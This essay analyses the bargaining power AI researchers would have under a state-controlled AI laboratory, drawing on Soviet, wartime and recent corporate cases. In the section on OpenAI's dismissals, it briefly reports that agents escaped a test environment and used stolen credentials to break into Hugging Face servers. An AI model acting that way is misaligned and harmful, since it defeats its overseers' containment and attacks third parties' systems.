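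Housing that comes with a job can tie an employee's whole family to it, because resigning might mean taking children out of school and a spouse out of a job. Such benefits work best where people can't buy the same things elsewhere. Shops outside the Soviet closed cities were often short of meat, but a well-paid American researcher can buy a house almost anywhere. For that researcher, the benefit that is hard to find elsewhere would be access to the state's computing power.

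The scientists did gain some control over how they worked. In 1949 officials canceled a conference that was expected to attack modern physics on ideological grounds. According to a well-known but disputed story, Kurchatov had warned Beria that without relativity and quantum mechanics there would be no bomb.

Soviet nuclear weapons scientists had far less influence over how the weapons were used. In 1961 Sakharov urged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests, but Khrushchev told him in front of other dinner guests to leave politics to the politicians. In 1962 Sakharov suggested reviving a proposal for a treaty that would ban all tests except those underground, and the Soviet Union signed one the next year. Nobody knows how much his suggestion mattered. After his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad in 1968, the authorities barred him from secret work.

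### Prison laboratories and Pyotr Kapitsa

The harshest Soviet arrangement was the prison laboratory, or *sharashka*. The secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and put him to work designing a bomber with other prisoners. In 1938 they arrested Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, and sent him to a labor camp in the far east before transferring him to Tupolev's group. Prisoners in these laboratories ate better than those in the camps and could hope for early release if a project succeeded. The police could send anyone who refused to cooperate back to a camp.

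In the bargaining formula, the state had made the engineers' outside option so poor that it could pay them almost nothing. Their aircraft still flew, so forced research can succeed. Engineers working toward a clear target may be easier to supervise than scientists who have to work out what the target should be.

The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for 13 years when the Soviet government refused to let him return there after a visit home in 1934. He did not resume his experiments. To get him working again, the government built him an institute in Moscow and paid Cambridge about £30,000 for his equipment. He later used his position to help others, and in 1939 he persuaded the authorities to release Lev Landau, a young theorist whom the secret police had held for a year.

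In August 1945 Stalin appointed Kapitsa to the committee in charge of the atomic bomb. Kapitsa soon complained to Stalin that Beria, who ran the project, was like a conductor who couldn't read the score. He also thought it was a mistake to copy the American approach, and asked to resign. Stalin released him in December. His letters object more to Beria and his management than to the bomb itself, so his resignation differs from Rotblat's, though he later said he had not wanted to work on weapons.

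In 1946 Kapitsa lost his institute and his post in charge of oxygen production. He set up a small laboratory at his country house outside Moscow with his son's help. He also lost a university post after staying away from celebrations of Stalin's 70th birthday in 1949. According to one general's account, Beria wanted to arrest him and Stalin refused. Kapitsa got his institute back in 1955, two years after Stalin died. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 without his help, as it had other physicists and detailed information from spies at Los Alamos.

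| Group | Could they quit? | What leaving cost | What they got for staying | Say over use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian scientists at Los Alamos | Yes | For young men, perhaps the draft; for Rotblat, silence | Modest pay, colleagues, urgent war work | Four were consulted; petitioners had no effect |
| Drafted engineers at Los Alamos | No | Military punishment | Army pay, skilled work away from combat | None |
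| Scientists in Soviet closed cities | Rarely, with permission | Home, supplies and career | High pay, good housing and food | Very little |
| Prisoners in Soviet laboratories | No | Return to a labor camp | Better food, hope of release | None |
| Kapitsa | Yes, after asking Stalin | His institute for nine years | An institute and influence, until he left | None over the bomb |

### What happened when Soviet scientists could leave

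When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its scientists became free to travel just as their pay fell sharply. Ganguli (2011) reports in *Saving Soviet Science* that some earned as little as 20 cents a month and many went unpaid at times. Dezhina and Graham (2002) describe leading scientists taking top positions abroad, while thousands of others left science. By 1993 the number of researchers had fallen by about 6 percent in the Academy of Sciences, and by about a third in industry and higher education.

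Close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States during the 1990s, according to census estimates in *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (Ganguli, 2014). *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli's study of more than 15,000 Russian scientists, found that those who emigrated were younger and more productive than those who stayed. An exit ban may therefore mainly hold back the scientists with the best offers elsewhere. But pay collapsed at the same time as the borders opened, so these figures can't show how many would have left if pay had held up.

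A grant program gives better evidence of what it took to keep people. In 1993 the financier George Soros paid $500 each, about a year's salary, to more than 26,000 scientists who had published at least three articles in leading journals since 1988. Ganguli compared scientists who just qualified with scientists who just missed out because one of their articles appeared in 1987. About half of the second group were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and the grant raised the share still publishing by about 40 percentage points.

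Nearly all of this effect came from outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other jobs and sources of funding. In Moscow the grant did not keep people in science, but among those who still published, it cut the share who moved abroad by about 32 percentage points. The estimates come from fairly small groups near the cutoff, so the exact figures are uncertain. Ganguli also concludes in the published version, *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), that the grants kept significantly more people in science. A frontier AI researcher would not stay for $500, but the result suggests that a modest payment can have a large effect when the alternatives are poor.

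Western governments worried that weapons scientists would sell their knowledge. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* reports a 2002–2003 survey of Russian scientists with knowledge of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. About 21 percent would consider moving to a country such as Iran or North Korea to work in their field, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Half of those surveyed had received Western grants, which seemed to make people less willing to go. Very few are known to have gone. Still, a government that lets pay collapse at a state AI laboratory may make researchers more willing to take their knowledge abroad, which its travel bans are meant to prevent.

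### Wartime job controls in Britain and the United States

Democracies have also stopped people from changing jobs, though mostly in wartime. In March 1941 Britain introduced Essential Work Orders, which eventually covered millions of workers. Workers in listed factories, mines and shipyards could not quit without an official's permission, so they could no longer threaten to leave. In exchange, their employers needed permission to dismiss them, except for serious misconduct, and had to pay them a guaranteed weekly wage.

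Britain banned most strikes in 1940 and sent disputes to arbitration, but the ban was hard to enforce. In January 1942 miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent struck over pay for working a difficult coal seam. A court jailed three union officials and fined about 1,000 miners. The strike continued, the government released the officials after 11 days, and hardly any of the miners paid their fines. Nobody else could dig the coal, and the miners won most of what they wanted.

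The United States relied more on restricting when other employers could hire workers. From 1943, workers who left an essential industry usually needed a "statement of availability" from their old employer or a government office before another employer could hire them. Without one, they often had to wait 60 days. They could still resign, but a rival offer was worth much less if they couldn't take it up for two months.

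The draft gave the government another way to discourage men from quitting. Men with essential jobs could be exempt from military service but might lose the exemption if they quit. In December 1944 the government told draft boards to call up men under 38 who had left essential work without permission. The Army's official history, *United States Army in World War II*, treats the draft as one of the sanctions behind wartime labor policy.

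Unlike Britain's Parliament, Congress never gave the government the power to direct civilians to jobs during the Second World War. In 1944 President Roosevelt asked for a national service law that would grant it. The House of Representatives passed a limited version in early 1945, but the Senate rejected the final bill that April, while the war was still on.

### What American law would allow today

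The Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026, would not let the government keep researchers in their jobs. It lets the president require companies to put defense contracts ahead of other work, but it excludes "contracts of employment". The government could perhaps order a company to deliver a model, but if the engineers building it resigned, the act would give neither the company nor the government a way to make them stay. The act also does not allow wage controls unless Congress separately approves them.

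The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, also bans "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. The Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down laws that punished people for quitting. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), it threw out a Florida law that made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then fail to do the work. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that workers' usual defense against bad pay or treatment is "the right to change employers". If they can't leave, he argued, the employer has no incentive to treat them better, which is the same point bargaining theory makes about outside options.

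The amendment protects the right to quit but doesn't guarantee another employer, so a researcher who could resign from the only frontier laboratory at any time would have no constitutional complaint about the lack of rivals. The government could also enforce many penalties for quitting that fall short of compulsion, such as the loss of a bonus.

Military service is the main exception. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that the draft is not involuntary servitude, and lower courts later let the government assign conscientious objectors to civilian work instead. The government could draft AI researchers into the Army and order them to work in a laboratory, as it did with soldiers at Los Alamos. Congress would first have to restore the president's power to draft people, which expired in 1973. It could aim the draft at particular skills, as it did in a 1950 law that let the government draft doctors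 and dentists well above the ordinary draft age.

Even a draft would miss many researchers, because current law requires only men aged 18 to 25 to register and exempts foreigners on temporary visas.

Researchers who volunteer for the military also give up some of their freedom to leave. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta. Officers can ask to resign, but the military can refuse or delay their resignation. If a state project offered its researchers commissions with high rank and good benefits, some might accept without considering that they could later dispute how the state used their work.

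### Strikes by federal staff and contractors' staff

Federal employees can resign, but they can't legally strike. Those who strike may lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year and a day. In August 1981 nearly 13,000 air traffic controllers walked out, demanding higher pay and a shorter week. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then fired more than 11,000 who had not. Supervisors, military controllers and those who had stayed at work kept most flights running. The government barred the fired strikers from returning to their old agency, a ban that lasted until 1993.

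The agency ran nearly all civilian air traffic control in the country, so a controller's skills were of little use elsewhere. This put the controllers in a similar position to researchers under a single state employer. They thought the government could not do without them and would give in, but they underestimated how long it could manage with a reduced staff.

An earlier strike, illegal under the same law, ended very differently. In March 1970 about 200,000 postal workers walked out, and President Nixon sent troops to New York to move the mail, which they did poorly. The government negotiated, gave the workers raises totaling 14 percent, and fired nobody. It could keep most aircraft flying after firing 11,000 controllers, but it had no substitute for 200,000 postal workers.

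A strike at a state AI laboratory could succeed or fail. The government would have few people to replace, as with the air traffic controllers, and AI systems might keep much of the work going. But it could not borrow experienced frontier researchers from the Army, as it borrowed controllers.

One researcher's resignation is not a strike, but a letter like the one 747 OpenAI employees signed in 2023 would be riskier in a federal laboratory. If staff resigned together and planned to return once the director gave in, a court might treat the resignations as a strike.

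Staff of a contractor-run laboratory have more freedom because their employer is private, and private employees can usually strike. In 2015 about 1,100 workers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles American nuclear weapons, struck for about six weeks over benefits. The government can ask a court to stop a strike that threatens national health or safety, but only for 80 days, after which the workers can walk out. It first used this power in 1948, in a dispute at Oak Ridge.

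These rights cover pay and working conditions much more clearly than the purpose of the work. A contractor's engineers who struck over their pensions would have legal protection, but engineers who struck because a model selected military targets might not. Even when people strike over pay or benefits, contractors can hire permanent replacements. Making researchers employees of a university or company would help them more in a dispute over pay or conditions than in one over how their work is used.

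### China's controls on travel by AI staff

China is now restricting the travel of AI researchers in peacetime, partly through published law. In July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued new exit and entry rules, which took effect on September 15. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, explains that officials can stop citizens from leaving if those citizens have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules and the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes the ban as covering people who are only suspected of such violations, which would give officials much more discretion.

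The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) confirms that China's travel rules came into force. Nobody yet knows how strictly officials will apply them. RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล* relays a report from the Japanese news agency Kyodo that the rules target technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies.

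The tighter controls on specific groups of AI staff are known only from press reports. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were advising AI leaders not to visit the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. In September it reported that the controls had spread to prominent start-up founders, and that some executives' spouses and children needed permission even for short trips.

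The Bloomberg reports rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese government has not published a list of the people affected. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) and 黃 repeat Bloomberg's account, so they don't confirm it independently. According to 黃, the measures are not a complete ban on travel, and it is unclear whether they apply to the families of everyone on the list. The reports are still plausible because China has long controlled travel by executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields.

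InternetUA links the tightening to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, which Beijing later forced Meta to undo. The controls may also prompt ambitious young researchers to emigrate early, before they become important enough to need permission.

A Chinese researcher who can't go abroad can still move from ByteDance to Tencent, and many do. Travel controls therefore weaken the threat to leave the country much more than the threat to leave an employer. If China merged its laboratories into one, going abroad would be the best remaining way to leave, and the same controls would block it. Beijing has a reason not to combine a merger with travel controls, since its own policy documents encourage researchers to move between companies and research institutes, according to the Cairo Review.

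The United States has restricted scientists' travel too. In 1952 the State Department refused the chemist Linus Pauling a passport because of his politics, and he missed a scientific meeting in London. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the department could not deny passports over political beliefs without authority from Congress. But in 1981 the Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. The case of a researcher who planned to take secret methods to a foreign laboratory would resemble Agee's more than Pauling's.

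### How likely these measures are in a peacetime democracy

A ban on strikes is the most likely measure, because it would apply automatically to anyone the US government employed directly. Limits on foreign travel are also likely for people with clearances, who already have to report personal trips abroad and sometimes need approval first. Extending those rules to every employee of a state laboratory would require little new law. A permit system for AI researchers at private companies, like the one reported in China, is much less likely, because it would require a new statute and would immediately be challenged in court.

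A closed site is plausible if people can choose whether to work there. The United States kept Oak Ridge gated until 1949 and Los Alamos until 1957. Residents needed passes, but they could resign and move away. A government worried about the theft of model weights might build something similar, perhaps with generous housing, though it would have to persuade researchers to leave San Francisco. Even during the war, isolation put some people off, and a housing shortage made it hard for Los Alamos to recruit and keep staff.

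Without a war, the state is unlikely to freeze job changes or draft researchers. The best evidence comes from May 1946, when a rail strike threatened to halt the American economy and Truman asked Congress for power to draft the strikers into the Army. News of a settlement reached him during his speech, but the House still approved the bill that day by 306 votes to 13. The Senate, which had a few more days to think, rejected the draft by 70 votes to 13. The House vote shows that legislators can accept compulsion very quickly, even when the strike that prompted it is already over.

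Making it a crime to resign from a civilian job is less likely still, because US courts would almost certainly strike it down under the Thirteenth Amendment. Most other democracies have signed international agreements against forced labor, which generally make exceptions for military service and for emergencies that threaten the life of the nation.

This ranking rests on a few countries and on events mostly before 1960. No democracy has taken over an industry whose workers were as well paid and as sought after abroad as AI researchers. The ranking also assumes that officials would not treat an AI race with China as the equivalent of a war. If they did, they would look to the laws of the 1940s, and the Senate might not have a few days to deliberate.

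## Judging how much damage departures would do

If a government cannot or will not stop researchers from resigning, it has to judge how much it needs them. The earlier example used a made-up figure of $3 million a year for what a single state employer loses when a researcher leaves. Evidence about organizations that lost their experts, and about how much research AI systems can now do, helps to judge what the real loss might be.

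### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Jhallard argues that a government could wreck a frontier laboratory by trying to control it. Nobody has a reliable method for building a leading model. Researchers choose the settings for a training run partly by intuition, and the results often surprise them. Much of what they know isn't written down, so officials who seized every file and chip would still not have it. Researchers also differ greatly in skill, and one at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. Hiring talented people is not enough either. Meta hired stars from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and had still not caught up by early 2026.

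Jhallard then imagines the government forcing Anthropic to remove a model's refusals to do military work. The staff comply, but they stop working late, communicate more formally and write memos to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long. Three or four key people leave within a month. The first to leave are probably senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, because they object most and can afford to go. Managers have to reorganize and train successors, which slows teams that had no part in the dispute. Investors and customers lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

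This is an insider's thought experiment, and its last steps depend on competitors that can take the customers and staff. A state monopoly would have no domestic competitor to fall behind, so the delay would matter mainly relative to China. If the American lead is about seven months, as jhallard estimated, a two-month delay would use up more than a quarter of it.

The claim about unwritten knowledge has good support from other fields. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built the laser, and none succeeded from published papers alone.

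US weapons laboratories once lost knowledge of this kind. Around 2000 they needed more of a secret warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that the government had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Recovering the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. The engineers eventually found that the original process had relied on an impurity that modern cleaning methods removed. The people who first made Fogbank had not known that the impurity mattered, so even interviewing them might not have helped.

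### Experts who died or were dismissed

Ordinary resignations are poor evidence of how much a person mattered, because people often leave projects that are already failing. Economists have therefore studied deaths and political dismissals, which remove people whether or not the work is going well.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang compared the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active with the coauthors of similar scientists who lived. After an eminent scientist's death, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The loss depended more on how close a coauthor's subject was to the scientist's than on whether the two worked in the same place, which suggests that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

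A later study by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), found that after a star died, collaborators published less in the star's field, but outsiders published about 8 percent more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become influential. A secret state laboratory would benefit less from outsiders because they could not read its work or easily join it.

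Fabian Waldinger studied the scientists whom the Nazi government dismissed from German universities starting in 1933, mostly because they were Jewish. Mathematics lost nearly a fifth of its professors within two years. Waldinger found in a 2012 paper that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed did not publish less because their departments had lost colleagues, even very good ones. But the departments never made up for the lost scientists' work. A fall of one standard deviation in the quality of a mathematics faculty also cut a doctoral student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points.

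Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares these dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times as much as losing 10 percent of its buildings. The departments recovered from the bombing after the war, but the damage from the dismissals lasted for decades. Computing clusters matter far more to an AI laboratory than lecture halls did to mathematicians, so the difference between losing people and losing equipment may be smaller there. But a government could replace chips more easily than a generation of experts.

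Evidence from companies suggests that replacing someone is hardest when few people outside have the same skills. *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, by Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining, used German employment records to follow small firms after 34,000 employees died unexpectedly. Colleagues in the same occupation were paid more for several years, presumably because the firm needed them to fill the gap and could not easily hire from outside. When a highly skilled worker or a manager died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, which suggests their own work had become less valuable. Where the dead person's occupation was rare in the local labor market, firms hired less from outside and paid their remaining staff more. A single frontier employer would face an extreme version of this problem, because nobody outside it would have recent experience of frontier work.

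Teams also build up value that a replacement does not bring. In a 2018 study of American inventors, Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell found that when an inventor died early, their co-inventors' patent output, weighted by citations, was 15 percent lower eight years later.

These results fit a moderate version of jhallard's argument. When an organization loses an expert, it loses that person's own work and a modest part of close collaborators' output, and the loss can last for years. None of the studies found that a whole group collapsed after losing one person. But university scientists seldom face a rival a few months behind them, and even a temporary loss could be very damaging to a laboratory in a race.

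### How much of the work AI can do

AI can now take over some of the work of a researcher who leaves. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, though a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In a survey Anthropic published in December 2025, 132 of its engineers and researchers estimated that they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of it. The share they can fully hand over is probably higher now, because models have improved a great deal since then.

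In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic.

DeepMind's 88 percent does not mean the company needs 88 percent of its staff. If an engineer who used to write ten changes a week can now steer fifty, each change still needs a person, but a fifth as many people could produce the same number. The company might keep everyone and attempt five times as much, or it might care less about losing any one of them. Also, the figure covers code, while the knowledge jhallard describes lies more in deciding which experiment to run and whether to trust the result.

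The table uses the bargaining formula to show what happens as AI takes over the work, with amounts in millions of dollars a year. In this example, the researcher can quit at any time and can always earn $1 million a year elsewhere, and both sides bargain on equal terms.

| Situation | Researcher's output | Replacement value | Pay | Employer's loss if the researcher leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
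| AI does much of the work | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| AI does nearly all of it | 10 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| AI makes the researcher more productive | 20 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

In the third row, the employer would refuse any demand that cost it more than $100,000 a year. Once the replacement value reaches 9, the researcher has no influence left, even though no law has changed and they are as free to leave as before. The laboratory must pay them at least 1, so it gains nothing by keeping them.

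The last row is the opposite case. AI tools can raise the output of a person with rare judgment more than they raise what the laboratory could achieve without that person. Jhallard thinks the last 50 people at a laboratory might keep enormous influence indefinitely, but that the number of irreplaceable researchers might also keep shrinking. Support, operations and finance staff would lose their influence first, then software engineers. A laboratory that depends on 200 researchers is hard to coerce, but one that depends on 15 executives resembles the defense contractors that the government has managed for decades.

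A patient government could therefore wait until it needed the researchers less and take control then. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies the same reasoning to everyone a ruler depends on. Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, but strikes might achieve nothing against leaders who could replace all of them with AI. Replacing them all would take AI that could surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields, and robots for the physical work. AI researchers would lose their leverage much sooner, because AI would only have to do their jobs.

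### When people leave together

A laboratory can often cover for one missing person because the remaining colleagues know some of the same things, but each further departure leaves fewer people to cover. Suppose four researchers know how to run the laboratory's largest training runs. If one leaves, the others work harder and the laboratory loses 3 units of value a year. If two leave, it loses 8. If all four leave, the runs stop and it loses 40. Suppose also that meeting a demand would reduce the laboratory's value by 25 units a year. The director could safely refuse it if only one researcher would leave over it, but would do better to grant it if all four would.

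Bargaining as a group helps workers who can replace one another, but workers who each do an essential part of a job may do better separately, as the economists Henrick Horn and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1988. If any one of the four could stop the training runs by leaving, each would already have a threat worth 40.

Automation may therefore weaken a single researcher's threat to leave long before it weakens a collective one. If most changes need a person to steer them but almost any experienced person will do, the laboratory can easily lose one researcher but could not manage if they all left.

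The difficulty is getting people to act together. Someone who would resign along with 50 colleagues may not want to resign alone. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example about a crowd of 100 people that applies equally well to resignations. Suppose one researcher will quit whatever happens, a second will quit once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, so that all 100 leave. If the second researcher would instead wait for two others, only the first quits, although the staff's opinions have hardly changed.

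A conditional pledge can help, because nobody risks leaving alone if each person promises to resign only when 50 have signed. A guaranteed job elsewhere helps too, and Fortune (2023) credits Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's staff that year with forcing the board to give in.

Secrecy makes such pledges very hard to organize. A state project might divide 400 researchers into 20 groups and tell each group only about its own work. If one group learns that its model will choose military targets, at most 20 people know of this reason to resign. Explaining it to the other 380 may be a crime, and the group can't tell how many of them would agree. If one member resigns and security officers keep the reason quiet, as they did with Rotblat, the departure doesn't prompt anyone else to leave.

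If the state divides researchers into separate groups, and only 20 people know how part of the system works, those 20 would be very hard to replace. The government could train spare experts in every group, but each would be another person who might leak secrets. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let scientists discuss their work across the whole laboratory, because Oppenheimer thought they would solve problems faster. This also let them discuss the bomb's purpose. The physicist Robert Wilson recalled organizing a meeting there about the bomb's effect on civilization, at which Oppenheimer argued for finishing the work. The scientists carried on, so being able to talk does not necessarily lead people to leave.

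### Hirschman's two claims

Hirschman's interest in exit and voice began with the Nigerian railways in the 1960s. He had expected competition from long-distance trucks to improve the railways, but they still carried goods badly. The customers who cared most about good service had moved to the trucks, and those who stayed complained less forcefully. The railways could survive losing these customers because the government covered their deficits. A state laboratory would also have public funding, so departures would hurt its research more than its budget.

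Hirschman argued from cases like this that exit can weaken voice. Some rulers and managers want their critics to leave. Latin American governments, he observed, had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. A state laboratory might likewise welcome the resignation of its strongest critics if it could manage without their work. If alignment researchers left first, as jhallard expects, they would no longer be there to object from inside.

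Hirschman also claimed that voice works better when the people complaining could leave. This is compatible with his first claim, because the possibility of leaving gives complaints force, while actual departures weaken voice. He thought loyalty often led people to put off leaving and try to change the organization first. Their complaints still carry weight as long as they might eventually go.

Loyalty can also keep people in their jobs too long. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War but did not resign in protest. They could tell themselves that policy would be even worse without them. President Johnson reportedly greeted one aide as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Once everyone expected the objection, it was easy to disregard.

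Hirschman returned to the subject in 1993 to explain the fall of East Germany. For decades, critics had left or been expelled to the West, which weakened the opposition at home. In 1989 Hungary opened its border, and thousands of East Germans left within weeks while television cameras filmed them. These departures brought people onto the streets, including some who chanted that they were staying. So a visible wave of departures can strengthen the opposition left behind, even though quiet, individual departures may weaken it.

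### Google's military contracts in 2018 and 2026

Google employees have twice tried to stop a Pentagon contract, and only the first attempt worked. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract. In 2026 Google went ahead with a deal to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite a letter of protest from employees. About 600 had signed the letter when news of the deal leaked, and the number later reached around 1,000, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

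Nearly 5 percent of the company supported the 2018 petition. About half of one percent supported the 2026 letter, since Google's parent company had more than doubled in size. One DeepMind researcher told the reporter, Nolan, that some employees had not heard of the letter or even the deal because Google never clearly announced that it was negotiating. Laura Nolan, a former employee who has the same surname and resigned over Maven, recalled that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Even without a secrecy law, a private company had thus made it harder for staff to find out who agreed with them.

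She also thought that layoffs, and the prospect of AI replacing engineers, had weakened employees' influence. That fits the bargaining formula, but Google also had more to lose by agreeing with its researchers, even if it valued them as much as before. Giving up Maven had cost little for a company with revenue of more than $100 billion a year. By 2026, Google's competitors had accepted similar terms, and the government had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing them.

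Having several rival employers helped the protesters less than it might seem, because someone who left Google over military use would have found similar contracts at OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic was the main exception. Competition also did little for the cause in 2018, because other contractors took over Maven after Google left. If Maven's researchers had all worked for one state laboratory and had won, the work might actually have stopped, but the laboratory would have had a much stronger reason to refuse their demands.

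Employees of competing companies also tried to keep their employers from undercutting one another. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and Fortune (2026) later put the total at nearly 900. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean asking for the same limits. Some employees of the two companies also backed Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity.

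Both companies signed anyway. Under Google's contract, its models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight, but lawyers told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon and that Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. OpenAI's staff and customers did win a concession. After dissent inside the company, a customer boycott and the departure of Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work, Altman called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Nobody can separate the effect of the staff from that of the customers, and a state laboratory that did not sell to the public would not face a customer boycott.

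*Pacing the Frontier* is a weaker test of staff influence, although it had more signatures than either of those letters. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Signing was fairly safe when senior people at the companies had signed too, and the request went to the government, which did not employ the signatories but would if they worked in a state laboratory.

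### Influence and dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI have had more success challenging the company's politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that supports pro-AI candidates. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May 2026 at which employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs about the company's links to the group. On June 1 OpenAI publicly distanced itself from Leading the Future, though one of the group's operatives had described the company as a "corporate funder" with "a say".

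Brockman later dropped plans to give another $25 million, and OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Curi reports that researchers and other employees claim some credit for the company's new approach to regulation. The company attributes its policy to the rapid progress of its technology, and people close to the industry point to growing public hostility toward AI. But an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to take safety and regulation seriously to keep top researchers, an example of Hirschman's second claim. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy.

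So far, departures have not silenced the people who stayed. After Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in protest, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. That looks more like East Germany in 1989 than the Nigerian railways. But Coxon could explain his reasons, and his colleagues could answer in public. Quieter departures may well have reduced internal criticism without anyone noticing, because nobody records the complaints people would have made had they stayed.

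In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

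OpenAI says the three researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information and broke the trust that its work requires. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's claim that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but OpenAI did not publish details or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

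The three published a letter a week later. They denied leaking to the press about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor, or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. Korbak said managers had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

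Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not released its evidence and the three have an interest in defending their own version. Korbak and Wang also report different reasons, so one dismissal could be fair and another unfair. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit outside auditors. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitment, and in November the company announced an agreement for METR to work inside it.

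The effect on their colleagues depends only partly on who is right. The three wrote that such abrupt dismissals were making current employees afraid to speak. In the running example, a fired researcher who can join a rival loses 0.5 a year, but one fired by the only employer loses 3. That larger loss discourages people from resigning and also makes them more afraid of dismissal, so a single employer could silence many of its staff by firing a few. Critics would no longer leave too easily, as Hirschman worried, but those who stayed would have more reason to keep quiet.

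### Staying and doing less

A researcher who can't win an argument or afford to leave can still work less hard. Jhallard points out that nobody can force a researcher to work an 80-hour week. If the researcher in the example does a fifth less work, the laboratory loses 2 a year and the researcher still earns 4. With a one in ten chance of being fired for it, the researcher's expected loss is 0.3 a year, compared with a certain loss of 3 from quitting.

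The laboratory might tolerate this even if it found out, because it would lose 3 by firing the researcher. Once AI systems could do nearly all of the work, as in the table's third row, it would lose only 0.1 and would have no reason to put up with a slowdown.

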